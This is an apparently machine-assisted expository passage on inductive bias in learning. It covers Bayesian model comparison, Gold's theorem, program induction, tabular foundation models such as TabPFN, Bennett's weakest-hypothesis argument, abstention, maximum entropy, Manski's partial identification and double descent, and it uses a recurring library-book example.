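A version of the size principle applies to whole classes of rules, which statisticians call models. The marginal likelihood of a model M is the average probability that its rules give to the data D, with each rule counted according to its prior weight within the model:

$$P(D \mid M) = \sum_{h \in M} P(h \mid M)\,P(D \mid h)$$

When the rules differ only in the settings of adjustable parameters, such as the coefficients of a formula, an integral replaces the sum.

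A model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to 1. A flexible model can fit many data sets, so it usually gives each one a small probability.

For the library, we can compare the ten rules that use at most one feature with the class of all 65,536 rules, weighting the rules equally within each class. Two of the ten fit the assistant's first six books, so the small class gives those six answers a probability of 1/5. In the large class, 1,024 rules fit, which gives a probability of 1/64. The answers therefore favour the small class by 12.8 to 1, even though both classes contain rules that fit. When the clerk lends out the seventh book, the small class's probability falls to zero, and the answers then favour the large class.

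In an example from *It's all in your head*, Fowlie (2026) compares two laws for a falling object's position, using measurements at four times. The first law has terms for the time and its square, and the second adds a term for the cube of the time. The measurements favour the simpler law by about 120 to 1, and the third measurement alone contributes a factor of about 18. The first two measurements largely fix the simpler law's two unknowns, so it predicts the third position within a narrow range, while the cubic law still allows a wide range.

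The penalty comes from the averaging, without any added preference for simplicity such as weighting each rule by its description length. Its size depends on the prior for the extra term. Fowlie's figure assumes that the cubic coefficient could easily be as large as 50 metres per second cubed. Someone looking for a tiny drift in the strength of gravity would expect a coefficient far below 1 metre per second cubed. With that prior, the two laws make nearly the same predictions, and the factor falls to about 1. So the marginal likelihood penalises a model for vague predictions, and an extra parameter adds almost no penalty if the learner already knows roughly what its value must be.

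### Learning from positive examples only

Children learning their first language are in much the same position as players of the number game. They hear plenty of sentences that belong to the language, but adults rarely tell them which sentences don't. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found in 1970 that parents approved or disapproved of what a child said mainly according to whether it was true rather than grammatical.

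In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that learning from positive examples alone can be impossible. In his setting, the learner hears an endless sequence of sentences from a language, in which every sentence of that language eventually appears. It guesses a language after each sentence, and succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct guess and never changes it. Gold showed that no learner can succeed for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

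Sets of numbers can represent languages in the proof. Suppose the class contains every finite set and the set of all even numbers.

1. An adversary repeats 2 until the learner guesses the set {2}. The learner must do so eventually, because {2} is in the class and could be the answer.
2. The adversary then repeats 2 and 4 until the learner guesses {2, 4}, adds 6, and carries on in the same way.
3. The full sequence contains every even number and nothing else, so the correct answer is the set of all even numbers. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often.

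A learner could avoid this problem by guessing "all even numbers" early and keeping to it, but it would then fail when the answer was {2, 4}. Gold showed that a learner can succeed on very large classes if it is also told which examples lie outside the language.

Robert Berwick's 1985 subset principle is a way to avoid mistakes that positive examples cannot correct. The learner guesses the smallest language in its class that fits the examples so far. A later sentence will show if the guess is too small, but every later sentence will fit a guess that is too large, so that mistake can last forever. The principle is useful only if the class is already restricted. In Gold's class, the smallest consistent language is always the list of sentences heard so far, so the learner never generalises. Many linguists concluded that children must be born with strong restrictions on which grammars they consider.

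Children do not strictly follow the subset principle, since they overgeneralise. An English-speaking child who has been saying "went" may begin to say "goed" as well, applying the regular past tense to an irregular verb, an error linguists call overregularisation. In 1992, Gary Marcus and colleagues examined 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs from 83 children and found that these errors were fairly rare, with a median rate of 2.5 per cent. Still, children make them for years and then stop, mostly without being corrected.

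One explanation is that children expect each verb to have a single past tense. Hearing "went" then counts as evidence against "goed", and the errors occur when a child can't recall the irregular form quickly enough. The size principle provides another explanation. Suppose one grammar allows only "went", while a second allows both forms and would produce each half the time. Every "went" a child hears is twice as likely under the first grammar. Even if she began by favouring the second by 100 to 1, hearing "went" seven times would reverse her preference, because $2^7$ is 128. If the second grammar would produce "goed" only 5 per cent of the time, she would need to hear "went" 90 times.

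This is consistent with Gold's theorem, because Gold required success on every possible sequence, including one an adversary arranged. The child in this example assumes that speakers choose freely among the forms their grammar allows, so a long absence of "goed" is evidence that the grammar excludes it. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner who makes this kind of assumption can learn a broad class of probabilistic grammars from positive examples alone.

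### Knowledge as a language of programs

A list of 33 arithmetical rules is enough for a number game, but most subjects need far more rules than anyone could list. One solution is to choose a small programming language and treat every program in it as a possible rule. The prior then depends on which basic operations the language has and how much weight each combination gets.

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) applied prior knowledge to handwriting, using 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. The paper's model, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the strokes, the simple pen movements that make up each stroke, and how the strokes join. The model learned from 30 of the alphabets which movements and joins are common, and the other 20 appeared only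 in the tests.

In the main test, a person or model was given one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5 per cent of the time, Bayesian program learning 3.3 per cent and a standard image-recognition network 13.5 per cent. Lake and colleagues also had the Bayesian model draw new examples, and in many cases judges could not tell its drawings from people's. The model needed only one example of each new character, but it had already been trained on hundreds of others, and its designers had chosen to represent characters as pen strokes.

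Searching through programs is slow because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) describes MPL (MetaProgram Learner), a model meant to reduce this search by starting with knowledge about how to find programs. MPL searches over "metaprograms", which are instructions for revising programs.

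The task was to work out how one list of numbers becomes another. For instance, [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and most people soon see that each number appears twice. MPL can find this rule in three steps. It memorises the examples, splits each list into its first number and the rest, and replaces whatever differs between the resulting lines with a variable.

The researchers tested 389 people on 100 such functions, with up to eleven examples of each. Average accuracy was 52 per cent, ranging from 4 per cent on the hardest function to 87 per cent on the easiest. At least half of the learners mastered 54 of the functions within eight examples.

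With 500,000 search steps per example, both MPL and Fleet, a model that searches for programs directly, matched human performance. When Rule and colleagues reduced the search to 5,000 steps, Fleet learned far fewer functions, while MPL still learned at least 84 per cent as many as before. MPL stayed within the range of human performance with as few as 20 steps. Fleet could express every program that MPL found, so the difference came from their inductive biases.

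MPL did much worse when its prior left out something a problem needed. Some problems needed recursion, in which a program applies itself again to the remainder of a list. MPL found suitable solutions in only 34.4 per cent of runs on these problems, compared with 97.0 per cent on problems that did not need recursion. It got no answers right on twelve functions, and for eleven of them it lacked a revision step for the kind of recursion involved. People did well on some functions of this kind, such as reversing a list or adding up its numbers. The researchers had also chosen most of the problems to suit MPL's techniques, so its match with people may be less close on other problems.

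Designers can express rules in ordinary language instead of inventing a language for them. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a model that does this, using a large language model to help find the rules and a prior that favours the kinds of rules people find natural.

### Knowledge from synthetic tasks

A designer can also put a prior into a neural network by training it on invented problems. Suppose the designer invents millions of libraries. Nine in ten use one of the ten rules with at most one feature, and the rest use a rule picked at random from all 65,536. For each library, the network receives six books with their answers and outputs the probability that a seventh must stay. Its average error is lowest when that probability equals the proportion of matching libraries, those with the same six books and answers, in which the seventh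 book must stay. Bayes' rule gives exactly this proportion for the designer's prior. For the assistant's six books and the old, large, red-labelled book from the ground floor, it is 99.6 per cent.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, applied this method to tables, such as medical records with one row per patient. They trained their network, TabPFN, on about 100 million synthetic tables. To make each table, a program drew a random diagram of causes and effects, assigned a random function to each link, and passed random numbers through the diagram. It then chose some points in the diagram as columns and another as the answer to predict. The functions included small neural networks and decision trees, and the program added noise and missing values. Given a real table, TabPFN takes the labelled rows as input and predicts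 the others in one pass, without changing its weights.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real data sets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, training on 90 per cent of the rows and repeating each test ten times. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each data set got 1 and the worst got 0. On the 29 data sets where the answer was a category, TabPFN averaged 0.939 in 2.8 seconds. CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, averaged 0.752 with its standard settings and 0.822 after four hours of tuning. On the 28 data sets where the answer was a number, TabPFN averaged 0.923 and CatBoost 0.872, both with standard settings. With half of the training rows, TabPFN did as well as the next best method did with all of them, so on these data sets the prior helped about as much as doubling the training data.

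The newest version, TabPFN-3.5, was released on 14 September 2026 and accepts tables of up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. Prior Labs, the company that makes it, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the TabPFN-3.5 family came first on all seven benchmarks tested. On TabArena, the standard benchmark, its best variant beat the strongest conventional method in 96 per cent of comparisons, but beat the strongest rival network of the same type in only 57 per cent.

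*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier networks of this type, including TabPFN-2.6, against eight conventional methods on 142 data sets. The networks did best on small tables whose test rows resembled the training rows. They lost to conventional methods on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the test rows come from a source not in the training rows, such as a new hospital. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, so they had no obvious incentive to report these weaknesses. In medicine, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage for the networks over older methods.

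For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed the synthetic tables to include more realistic grouped data. The new version matched the best conventional methods on real grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, but those methods still led when the comparison included larger tables. This suggests designers can improve a prior once they know what it lacks. However, Prior Labs also doubled the network's width and changed how it processes numbers, so the new prior cannot be credited with all of the improvement.

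None of these tests used only a handful of examples. Even the smallest tables in *Beyond IID* had at least 100 training rows, compared with the four numbers in Tenenbaum's game.

### Where the prior comes from

The designers of all these systems had relevant information before the examples arrived. Tenenbaum had people's judgements of similarity, Lake and colleagues had 30 alphabets, and Rule and colleagues chose the revision steps. Designers of neural networks for tabular data differ over where this prior information should come from. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes some networks that train on synthetic causal diagrams, one that mixes these with groups of decision trees, and others that train on real tables.

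The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that researchers can make a Bayesian model fit almost any result if they can adjust the prior and the likelihood after seeing people's behaviour. This criticism is partly fair for the number game, because its list of rules came partly from human data. It is weaker for Bayesian program learning and TabPFN, because both made accurate predictions about characters and tables they had not been trained on.

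A learner can also acquire a prior from earlier problems. Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Tenenbaum modelled this in 2007 using Nelson Goodman's example of bags of marbles. Someone who has opened several bags and found a single colour in each will guess the colour of every marble in a new bag after seeing just one. Similarly, if one feature has decided the matter in each of the assistant's last twelve libraries, she might reasonably expect one feature to decide it in the next. If she began by treating every proportion of such libraries as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 13/14 that the next library will be one of them.

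A strong prior can develop this way without anyone supplying it by hand. But she still has to assume that the next library resembles the last twelve, because otherwise the counting argument of Ebtekar and colleagues applies.

### When the prior is wrong

Bayesians often reply that the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. This is true if the prior gives the correct rule some weight and the examples are enough to distinguish that rule from the alternatives, but the number of examples needed varies enormously.

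Suppose the correct rule is "powers of two" and the learner begins by favouring "even numbers" by a million to one. Each random example multiplies the odds in favour of the correct rule by 8.3, so she changes her mind after seven examples. Now suppose the correct rule is "powers of two except 32" and she begins by favouring "powers of two" by only 1,000 to 1. Each example multiplies the odds by 6/5, so she needs 38 examples to change her mind. If she initially gave the correct rule a probability of zero, no number of examples would lead her to accept it.

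Her stated confidence gives no warning of this, since it comes from the same prior as her predictions. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about TabPFN, whose uncertainty estimates depend closely on the synthetic tables its designers chose.

A cautious learner can reserve some weight for rules she considers unlikely. The prior for the invented libraries did this by putting 90 per cent on the ten simplest rules and 10 per cent on all 65,536. The reserve barely weakens her predictions while the simple rules keep working. But when the clerk lends out the seventh book, which had a 99.6 per cent probability of staying, none of the ten simple rules fits. The assistant learns that either her knowledge of libraries was wrong or the clerk made a mistake, but all the weight has now moved to the reserve, which gives even odds on every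 kind of book she has not seen.

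## The case for assuming as little as possible

A preference for short rules and a strong prior both give the assistant firm predictions about books she has never seen, and the seventh book showed that those predictions can be wrong. The third proposal is that she should assume no more than her examples require. Computer scientists, physicists and economists have all developed versions of this idea.

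### Short rules can assume a lot

A short rule can still assume a lot. "Old books stay and the rest go out" has only one condition, but it gives an answer for all sixteen kinds of book, including the ten the assistant has not seen. She could instead say, "Old books with a red label stay, new books without one go out, and I don't know about the rest." That rule has four conditions but assumes less, because it gives an answer for only eight kinds, six of which she has already seen.

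The longer instruction is a constraint rather than a rule, because it leaves some cases open. We can measure how much each one assumes by counting the combinations of book and answer that it allows; the more it allows, the less it assumes. Of the 32 possible combinations, two for each kind of book, the short rule allows 16 and the longer constraint allows 24. A bare list of her six observations assumes the least, allowing 26 combinations because it leaves every other kind of book open. It is also the longest description, with 24 conditions.

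### The weakest hypothesis

Bennett (2023) argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* that a learner should choose the consistent hypothesis that rules out the least. His hypotheses are constraints, defined as follows.

- A vocabulary is a finite set of facts, each of which holds in some states of the world and not in others. A statement is any set of these facts that can all hold together.
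- The extension of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, or in other words every fuller description that it leaves possible. Its weakness is the size of this extension, and its description length is the number of facts in it.
- A task consists of some situations and the correct decisions in them. A hypothesis fits the task if the decisions it allows in those situations are exactly the correct ones.
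- A small task is the child of a larger one, its parent, if the parent includes all its situations and correct decisions. The learner chooses a hypothesis that fits the child and hopes that it also fits the parent.

Bennett's theorem assumes that every task is equally likely. He claims that, under this assumption, choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the child gives the best chance of fitting the parent, and that no criterion unrelated to weakness does as well. A simplified version of his proof treats each combination of book and answer as a decision.

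1. The ten unseen kinds of book give 20 combinations. A parent task can count any set of these as correct, so there are $2^{20}$ possible parents.
2. Suppose a hypothesis allows k of the 20 combinations. It covers every parent whose correct decisions all lie among those k, and there are $2^k$ such parents.
3. The probability that it covers the true parent is therefore $2^{k-20}$, which is highest when k is largest.

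"Old books stay" allows 10 of the 20 combinations, so its probability is 1 in 1,024. The four-condition constraint allows 18, so its probability is 1 in 4.

The second step does not match Bennett's definition of fitting a task. The definition requires the allowed decisions to be exactly the correct ones, but the proof only requires the correct decisions to be among those allowed. Under the definition, each hypothesis fits exactly one of the $2^{20}$ parents, so all hypotheses have the same probability and weakness makes no difference.

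The gap matters once the assistant has to give an answer. Suppose each kind of book has one right answer and all combinations of answers are equally likely. The four-condition constraint has a 1 in 4 chance of being compatible with the truth, but it leaves eight kinds open. If she tosses a coin for each of those eight, she has a 1 in 256 chance of getting them all right. Her chance of getting all ten unseen kinds right is then 1 in 1,024, the same as with "old books stay". A weaker hypothesis is less likely to exclude the right answer, but it doesn't make her more likely to give it.

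### Does the uniform assumption beg the question?

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) defends the uniform distribution as impartial. In his account, the only kind of value judgement in the environment is whether something exists. A task adds a judgement about which outcomes are correct, and because the environment is impartial about that, he treats all tasks as equally likely. But this kind of equal weighting leads to the no-free-lunch theorem, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to the weighting applies here too. If every set of correct decisions is equally likely, the six books carry no information about the other ten kinds. The uniform assumption therefore doesn't support weak hypotheses by itself. Bennett's theorem favours them because its proof counts a hypothesis as successful whenever it allows the right answer, even if it also allows the wrong one.

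The weakest hypothesis of all, "anything goes", fails because it allows wrong answers for the six books the assistant has seen. A hypothesis that excludes those answers will usually exclude some answers for other books too, because she can only use the facts in her vocabulary. If she can only express conditions that apply to all old or all red-labelled books, she can't correct six answers one at a time. But if her vocabulary lets her simply list the six observations, that list is the weakest hypothesis that fits, and it predicts nothing about new books. The choice of vocabulary therefore matters as much here as the choice of language does for description length.

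Bennett uses vocabularies to explain why short rules seem to work. With an unlimited vocabulary, every hypothesis can be expressed as a single fact, so length can't distinguish between them. He argues that when the vocabulary is limited, a process such as natural selection will tend to give short forms to constraints that are useful for many purposes. Simplicity would then be correlated with good generalisation without causing it. This explanation is plausible, but the formal argument for it relies on the theorem about weakness.

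### The experiments with binary arithmetic

Bennett also compared the two criteria on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem had four bits of input, encoding two numbers from 0 to 3, and four bits of output. Each operation therefore had 16 possible problems. In each trial, a program was given a random selection of solved problems and found both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis in propositional logic that fitted them. A hypothesis succeeded only if it reproduced all 16 answers. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each sample size. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, with 95 per cent margins of error.

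| Examples seen, of 16 | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 ± 4 | 10 ± 4 | 5 ± 3 | 1 ± 1 |
| 10 | 27 ± 6 | 13 ± 5 | 16 ± 5 | 8 ± 3 |
| 14 | 68 ± 11 | 24 ± 10 | 46 ± 6 | 21 ± 5 |

Bennett reports that the weakest hypothesis generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. Both figures come from the trials with six examples, where successes were rare. The 1.1 is the ratio of 11 to 10 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error, and the 5 is the ratio of about a dozen successes to two or three. In the results for 10 and 14 examples, which are more reliable, the weakest hypothesis succeeded 2 to 2.8 times as often as the shortest. Bennett's later paper gives the improvement as 110 to 500 per cent, but 1.1 to 5 times the rate is an improvement of 10 to 400 per cent.

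These trials required an exact match, so a hypothesis that left the answers to new problems open would have failed. This makes them good evidence that choosing the weakest hypothesis can produce definite and correct predictions. They do not test the theorem, because addition and multiplication are very regular tasks, not random draws from all possible tasks. The experiments also used only one way of writing hypotheses, and the shortest hypothesis might have done better with another.

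### Large extensions and small ones

Bennett's advice seems to contradict the size principle, which favours small extensions. After 16, 8, 2 and 64 in the number game, the size principle strongly favours "powers of two", whereas a learner who preferred the larger extension would choose "even numbers".

The better choice depends on where the examples came from. The size principle is right if they are random draws from the numbers the program accepts. If a friend picked them without regard to the rule, they don't favour either extension. In that case, the larger extension is safer if the only mistake that matters is rejecting a number the program accepts. If wrongly accepting a number is just as bad, neither extension is better in general, and the learner has to rely on her prior.

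A learner that prefers short descriptions can also avoid rules that are too broad. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) describes a learner that adds a restriction to a grammar only when it saves more bits in encoding the sentences than it takes to state. In the number game, picking out one of 50 even numbers takes 5.6 bits, and picking out one of six powers of two takes 2.6. If "powers of two" takes ten more bits to state than "even numbers", it gives the shorter total description after four examples. This calculation also assumes that the examples came from the rule.

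### Answering only when all consistent rules agree

A learner can avoid choosing between the rules that fit every example so far by keeping all of them. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Tom Mitchell named the set of all such rules in a model class the "version space". A cautious learner answers when all the rules in the version space agree and abstains otherwise.

Suppose the assistant considers only the ten rules with at most one feature. After six books, her version space contains only "old books stay" and "red-labelled books stay". These two rules agree on eight kinds of book, the six she has seen and two she has not. They disagree on old books without a red label and new books with a red label, so she asks the clerk about those. One answer eliminates one of the rules, and she can then answer for all sixteen kinds.

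If the true rule is in her class, she never makes a mistake. No other learner with the same guarantee can answer more often, because when two consistent rules disagree, either might be true, so any answer might be wrong. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) credits this result to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener. She can answer every new case except those on which the consistent rules disagree, so if the eight disputed kinds make up 30 per cent of new books, she can answer for the other 70 per cent.

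The guarantee fails if the true rule is outside the class. Under both of her rules, large, old, red-labelled books from the ground floor, like the seventh, had to stay, so she would have confidently given that answer, but the clerk lent the book out. She could protect herself by starting with all 65,536 rules, but then the 1,024 that fit would split evenly on each of the ten unseen kinds, so she would have to abstain on all of them.

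Between these extremes, how quickly abstention declines depends on the class. Suppose she knows that books printed before some year stay and later ones go, but doesn't know the year. She abstains only on books dated between the latest she has seen kept and the earliest she has seen removed. On average, this gap contains about 10 per cent of new books after she has seen 20 random books, and about 2 per cent after 100.

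Now suppose the rule is that books printed within some range of years stay, and all of the first 100 books go out. Any date she has not seen could fall in a narrow range that misses all 100 books, so she has to abstain on every new date. A less cautious learner would predict that every book goes out, and would probably be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time, because if more than 3 per cent of books stayed, the first 100 would usually have included at least one of them.

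Low capacity does not ensure that a learner can soon stop abstaining. Ranges have a VC dimension of only 2, but *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) explains that the best possible rate depends on a different measure, the star number. This is the size of the largest set of cases for which some rule has, for each case, an alternative rule that differs from it on that case alone. The star number is 2 for a cut-off year but infinite for ranges.

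*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies the same principle to classifiers that represent each case as a point in space. The learner has a fixed pool of cases and can ask for the labels of only some of them. It considers every classifier that fits those labels and whose score changes by no more than a fixed amount per unit of distance. Suppose that limit is 2, a score above zero means "yes", and a case labelled "yes" must score at least 1. A case 0.3 units away must then score at least 0.4, so every such classifier says yes. At 0.6 units the score could be as low as −0.2, so the classifiers may disagree and the learner may have to abstain. The learner's assumption is the limit on how fast scores can change, and a tighter limit lets it answer more cases.

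### Maximum entropy

Some decisions require a probability even when the learner knows very little. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that she should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that meet the known constraints. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Jaynes's best-known example is a die whose average roll over many throws is 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Many distributions have this average, including one in which the die shows only fours and fives, equally often. But choosing that distribution means assuming that the other four faces never come up, which the average gives no reason to believe.

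Maximising H with the average fixed gives probabilities of the form

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{\lambda j}}$$

and an average of 4.5 requires λ to be about 0.371. Each face is then 1.45 times as probable as the one below it. From one to six, the probabilities are 5.4, 7.9, 11.4, 16.5, 24.0 and 34.7 per cent.

Counting sequences of rolls gives a reason for this choice. Twenty rolls that average 4.5 add up to 90. Ten fours and ten fives can occur in 184,756 orders. One 1, two 2s, two 3s, three 4s, five 5s and seven 6s also add up to 90, but can occur in about 168 billion orders. These proportions are close to the maximum-entropy ones. If every sequence with the right total is equally likely, proportions like these are far more probable than an even split between fours and fives.

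The argument assumes that the sequences are equally likely before the average is known, and that assumption depends on how the learner divides up the possibilities. With no constraints, maximum entropy gives a six a probability of 1/6 if she lists six faces, but 1/2 if she lists only "six" and "not six". She also cannot generalise from examples by maximum entropy alone. If she applies it to the 65,536 library rules with the six answers as the only constraint, all 1,024 consistent rules get equal weight, and every unseen kind of book has even odds of staying. She can learn about unseen books only from constraints that connect them to the ones she has seen.

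### Partial identification

Economists urge similar caution. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. A quantity is partially identified if the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

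*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) uses election polls as an example. American pollsters commonly get responses from fewer than 2 per cent of the people they approach. Suppose exactly 2 per cent respond, and 52 per cent of them support a candidate. With no assumption about everyone else, her support could be anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent, and a larger poll with the same response rate would not narrow that range. Many researchers assume that people who don't respond have the same views as those who do, which puts her support at exactly 52 per cent. A weaker assumption, that support in the two groups differs by at most five percentage points, gives a range from 47.1 to 56.9 per cent. This range is much more useful, though it still doesn't show whether she has a majority.

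Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions but make them less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". But some fairly modest assumptions can narrow a range considerably. In one of his examples, the data on three doctors' patients put the probability of survival at 0.4 to 0.7 for the first group, 0.2 to 0.6 for the second and 0.5 to 1 for the third. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6.

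Manski criticises Occam's razor because it tells scientists to pick one hypothesis when several fit the data. He knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He also objects that Milton Friedman, who recommended simplicity as one criterion for choosing, never explained why scientists should choose a single hypothesis. They could instead report what each plausible hypothesis predicts.

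This is a strong objection to treating simplicity as evidence of truth. It is weaker against Sterkenburg's argument, which Manski quotes, because that argument does not assume that the truth is simple. Sterkenburg is concerned with errors from finite samples, and limiting capacity can reduce those errors. Manski is mainly concerned with rules that would still fit an unlimited sample, such as the rules about age and labels at a desk where the two always go together.

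### Acting without choosing a rule

A decision-maker can often act sensibly without deciding which hypothesis is true. Suppose the probability of survival is between 0.5 and 0.6 with treatment A and between 0.3 and 0.9 with treatment B. A doctor who follows the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst case, chooses A because its lowest probability of survival is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for B.

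Minimax regret can lead to a different choice. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best available choice would have been. Choosing A could lead to a regret of up to 0.4, if A's probability is 0.5 and B's is 0.9. Choosing B could lead to a regret of up to 0.3, if B's is 0.3 and A's is 0.6. The doctor who wants to minimize the largest possible regret therefore chooses B. If she can divide her patients between the treatments, Manski's formula assigns B to 57 per cent of them, which reduces the largest possible regret to about 0.17 per patient.

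Manski acknowledges that a decision-maker who works this way can't claim her choice is optimal, only that it is reasonable. Someone who accepts only one theory could claim to have found the best policy, but that claim would depend on the theory being right.

The approach can also be very cautious when there are few examples. Suppose that wrongly lending a book is 100 times as bad for the library as wrongly refusing one. The assistant's two rules disagree on eight kinds of book, and she refuses to lend any of them to limit her possible regret. Whichever rule is true, four of those refusals are unnecessary. If she instead considers all 1,024 rules consistent with the examples, she refuses all ten unseen kinds.

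Dominitz and Manski suggest the word "nihilist" for someone who ignores credible information and so considers too many possibilities. They admit they have no precise definition of "credible". An assistant who knows that libraries rarely restrict books by odd combinations of size and floor could reasonably discard most of the 1,024 rules, but she couldn't tell which ones from the six books alone.

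## Do flexible networks already prefer simple rules, and is that why they generalise?

Sterkenburg's case for simplicity doesn't explain why very large neural networks predict well when nobody has limited their capacity. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. Large networks have so many weights that they can fit almost any labelling of their training examples, and their designers often add no penalty for complexity. The argument from capacity therefore gives no reason to trust these networks on new cases. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why networks with far too many weights don't overfit. A prominent answer today is that training selects simple rules, even though nobody designed it to.

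### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated the problem clearly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They randomly reassigned every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on these labels, using the same settings as for the true labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks trained with no penalty on the weights and no altered copies of the pictures.

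| Network | Weights | Real labels, training | Real labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | 100 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

Every network fitted the random labels almost perfectly but scored about 10 per cent on the test pictures, no better than chance. The networks could also fit pictures made of random pixels. A larger network fitted 95 per cent of the random labels on about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share that were random. A network can therefore memorise wrong labels and still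 use the pattern in the correct ones.

The usual penalties don't explain the good test scores either. Adding a penalty on large weights and training on randomly cropped pictures raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8 to 89.1 per cent, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them.

Capacity cannot explain why networks generalise from real labels but not from random ones, because the model class is the same in both cases. A class that can fit every labelling of m examples has a VC dimension of at least m, so the error term for uniform convergence exceeds 1. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the rules training can reach do not form a low-capacity class either. If they did, training error would be close to true risk, which is 90 per cent for a network trained on random labels. That network's actual training error was close to zero.

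Noisy labels lead to the same conclusion. Suppose 10 per cent of labels, both in the sample and in future cases, are wrong at random. No rule can then have a true risk below 10 per cent, so a network with no training errors has a generalisation gap of at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it has seen. No theorem under which the gap shrinks to zero as the sample grows can apply to such a network.

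This is consistent with the classical theorems, which guarantee a small gap when capacity is low but don't imply a large gap when capacity is high. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that bounds based on a network's architecture alone are usually too weak. Informative bounds must also use other information, such as the structure of the data, the training method or how far the trained network can be compressed.

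### Double descent

Textbooks have long taught that error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve as a model becomes more flexible, falling while the model picks up real patterns and rising once it starts to overfit. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that error often falls again beyond the interpolation threshold, the point where the model is just flexible enough to fit every training example. They called this pattern double descent, and the second fall typically takes error below the bottom of the U.

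In one experiment, a model learned to recognise handwritten digits from 10,000 examples. It added together many random wave-shaped functions of the image, called features, and training set only the weight of each feature. With 10,000 features, exactly at the threshold, the model had no predictive ability. Adding more features improved it dramatically, and eventually it did better than the best model below the threshold. A network with one hidden layer behaved similarly. It had to learn ten output scores for each of 4,000 digits, and its threshold came at about 40,000 weights, or some 50 hidden units.

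At the threshold there is generally only one way to fit all the examples, so the model has to use it, even if it is jagged. Beyond the threshold there are infinitely many, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest norm, a measure of the overall size of the coefficients. Suppose a single example needs the answer 1, and every feature has the value 1 on it. With one feature, the coefficient must be 1. With four features, each coefficient can be ¼, and the sum of their squares falls from 1 to ¼. In a test with ten data points, the scaled norm was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the fit with 4,000 looked much smoother.

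Here the researchers chose the smallest-norm solution themselves, but training can also lead to small norms without anyone specifying them. Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent on linear models always ends at a small-norm solution.

Sterkenburg and colleagues call a perfect fit that still predicts well "benign interpolation". They avoid the common phrase "benign overfitting" because overfitting already implies bad predictions. In 2023 Alicia Curth and colleagues disputed the curve as Belkin and colleagues drew it. They argued that for several of the methods other than deep networks, the curve loses its second descent and becomes an ordinary U if one measures capacity by the effective number of parameters.

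### A large class with a soft preference

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that benign interpolation and double descent need no new theory. He advises keeping the model class as large as possible and giving it a "soft inductive bias", his term for preferring some solutions without ruling any out, like the library assistant's ranking of rules by their number of features.

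Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many powers of x, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$, which a learner fits by minimising

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The penalty grows with the power, so the learner uses higher powers only where the data require them.

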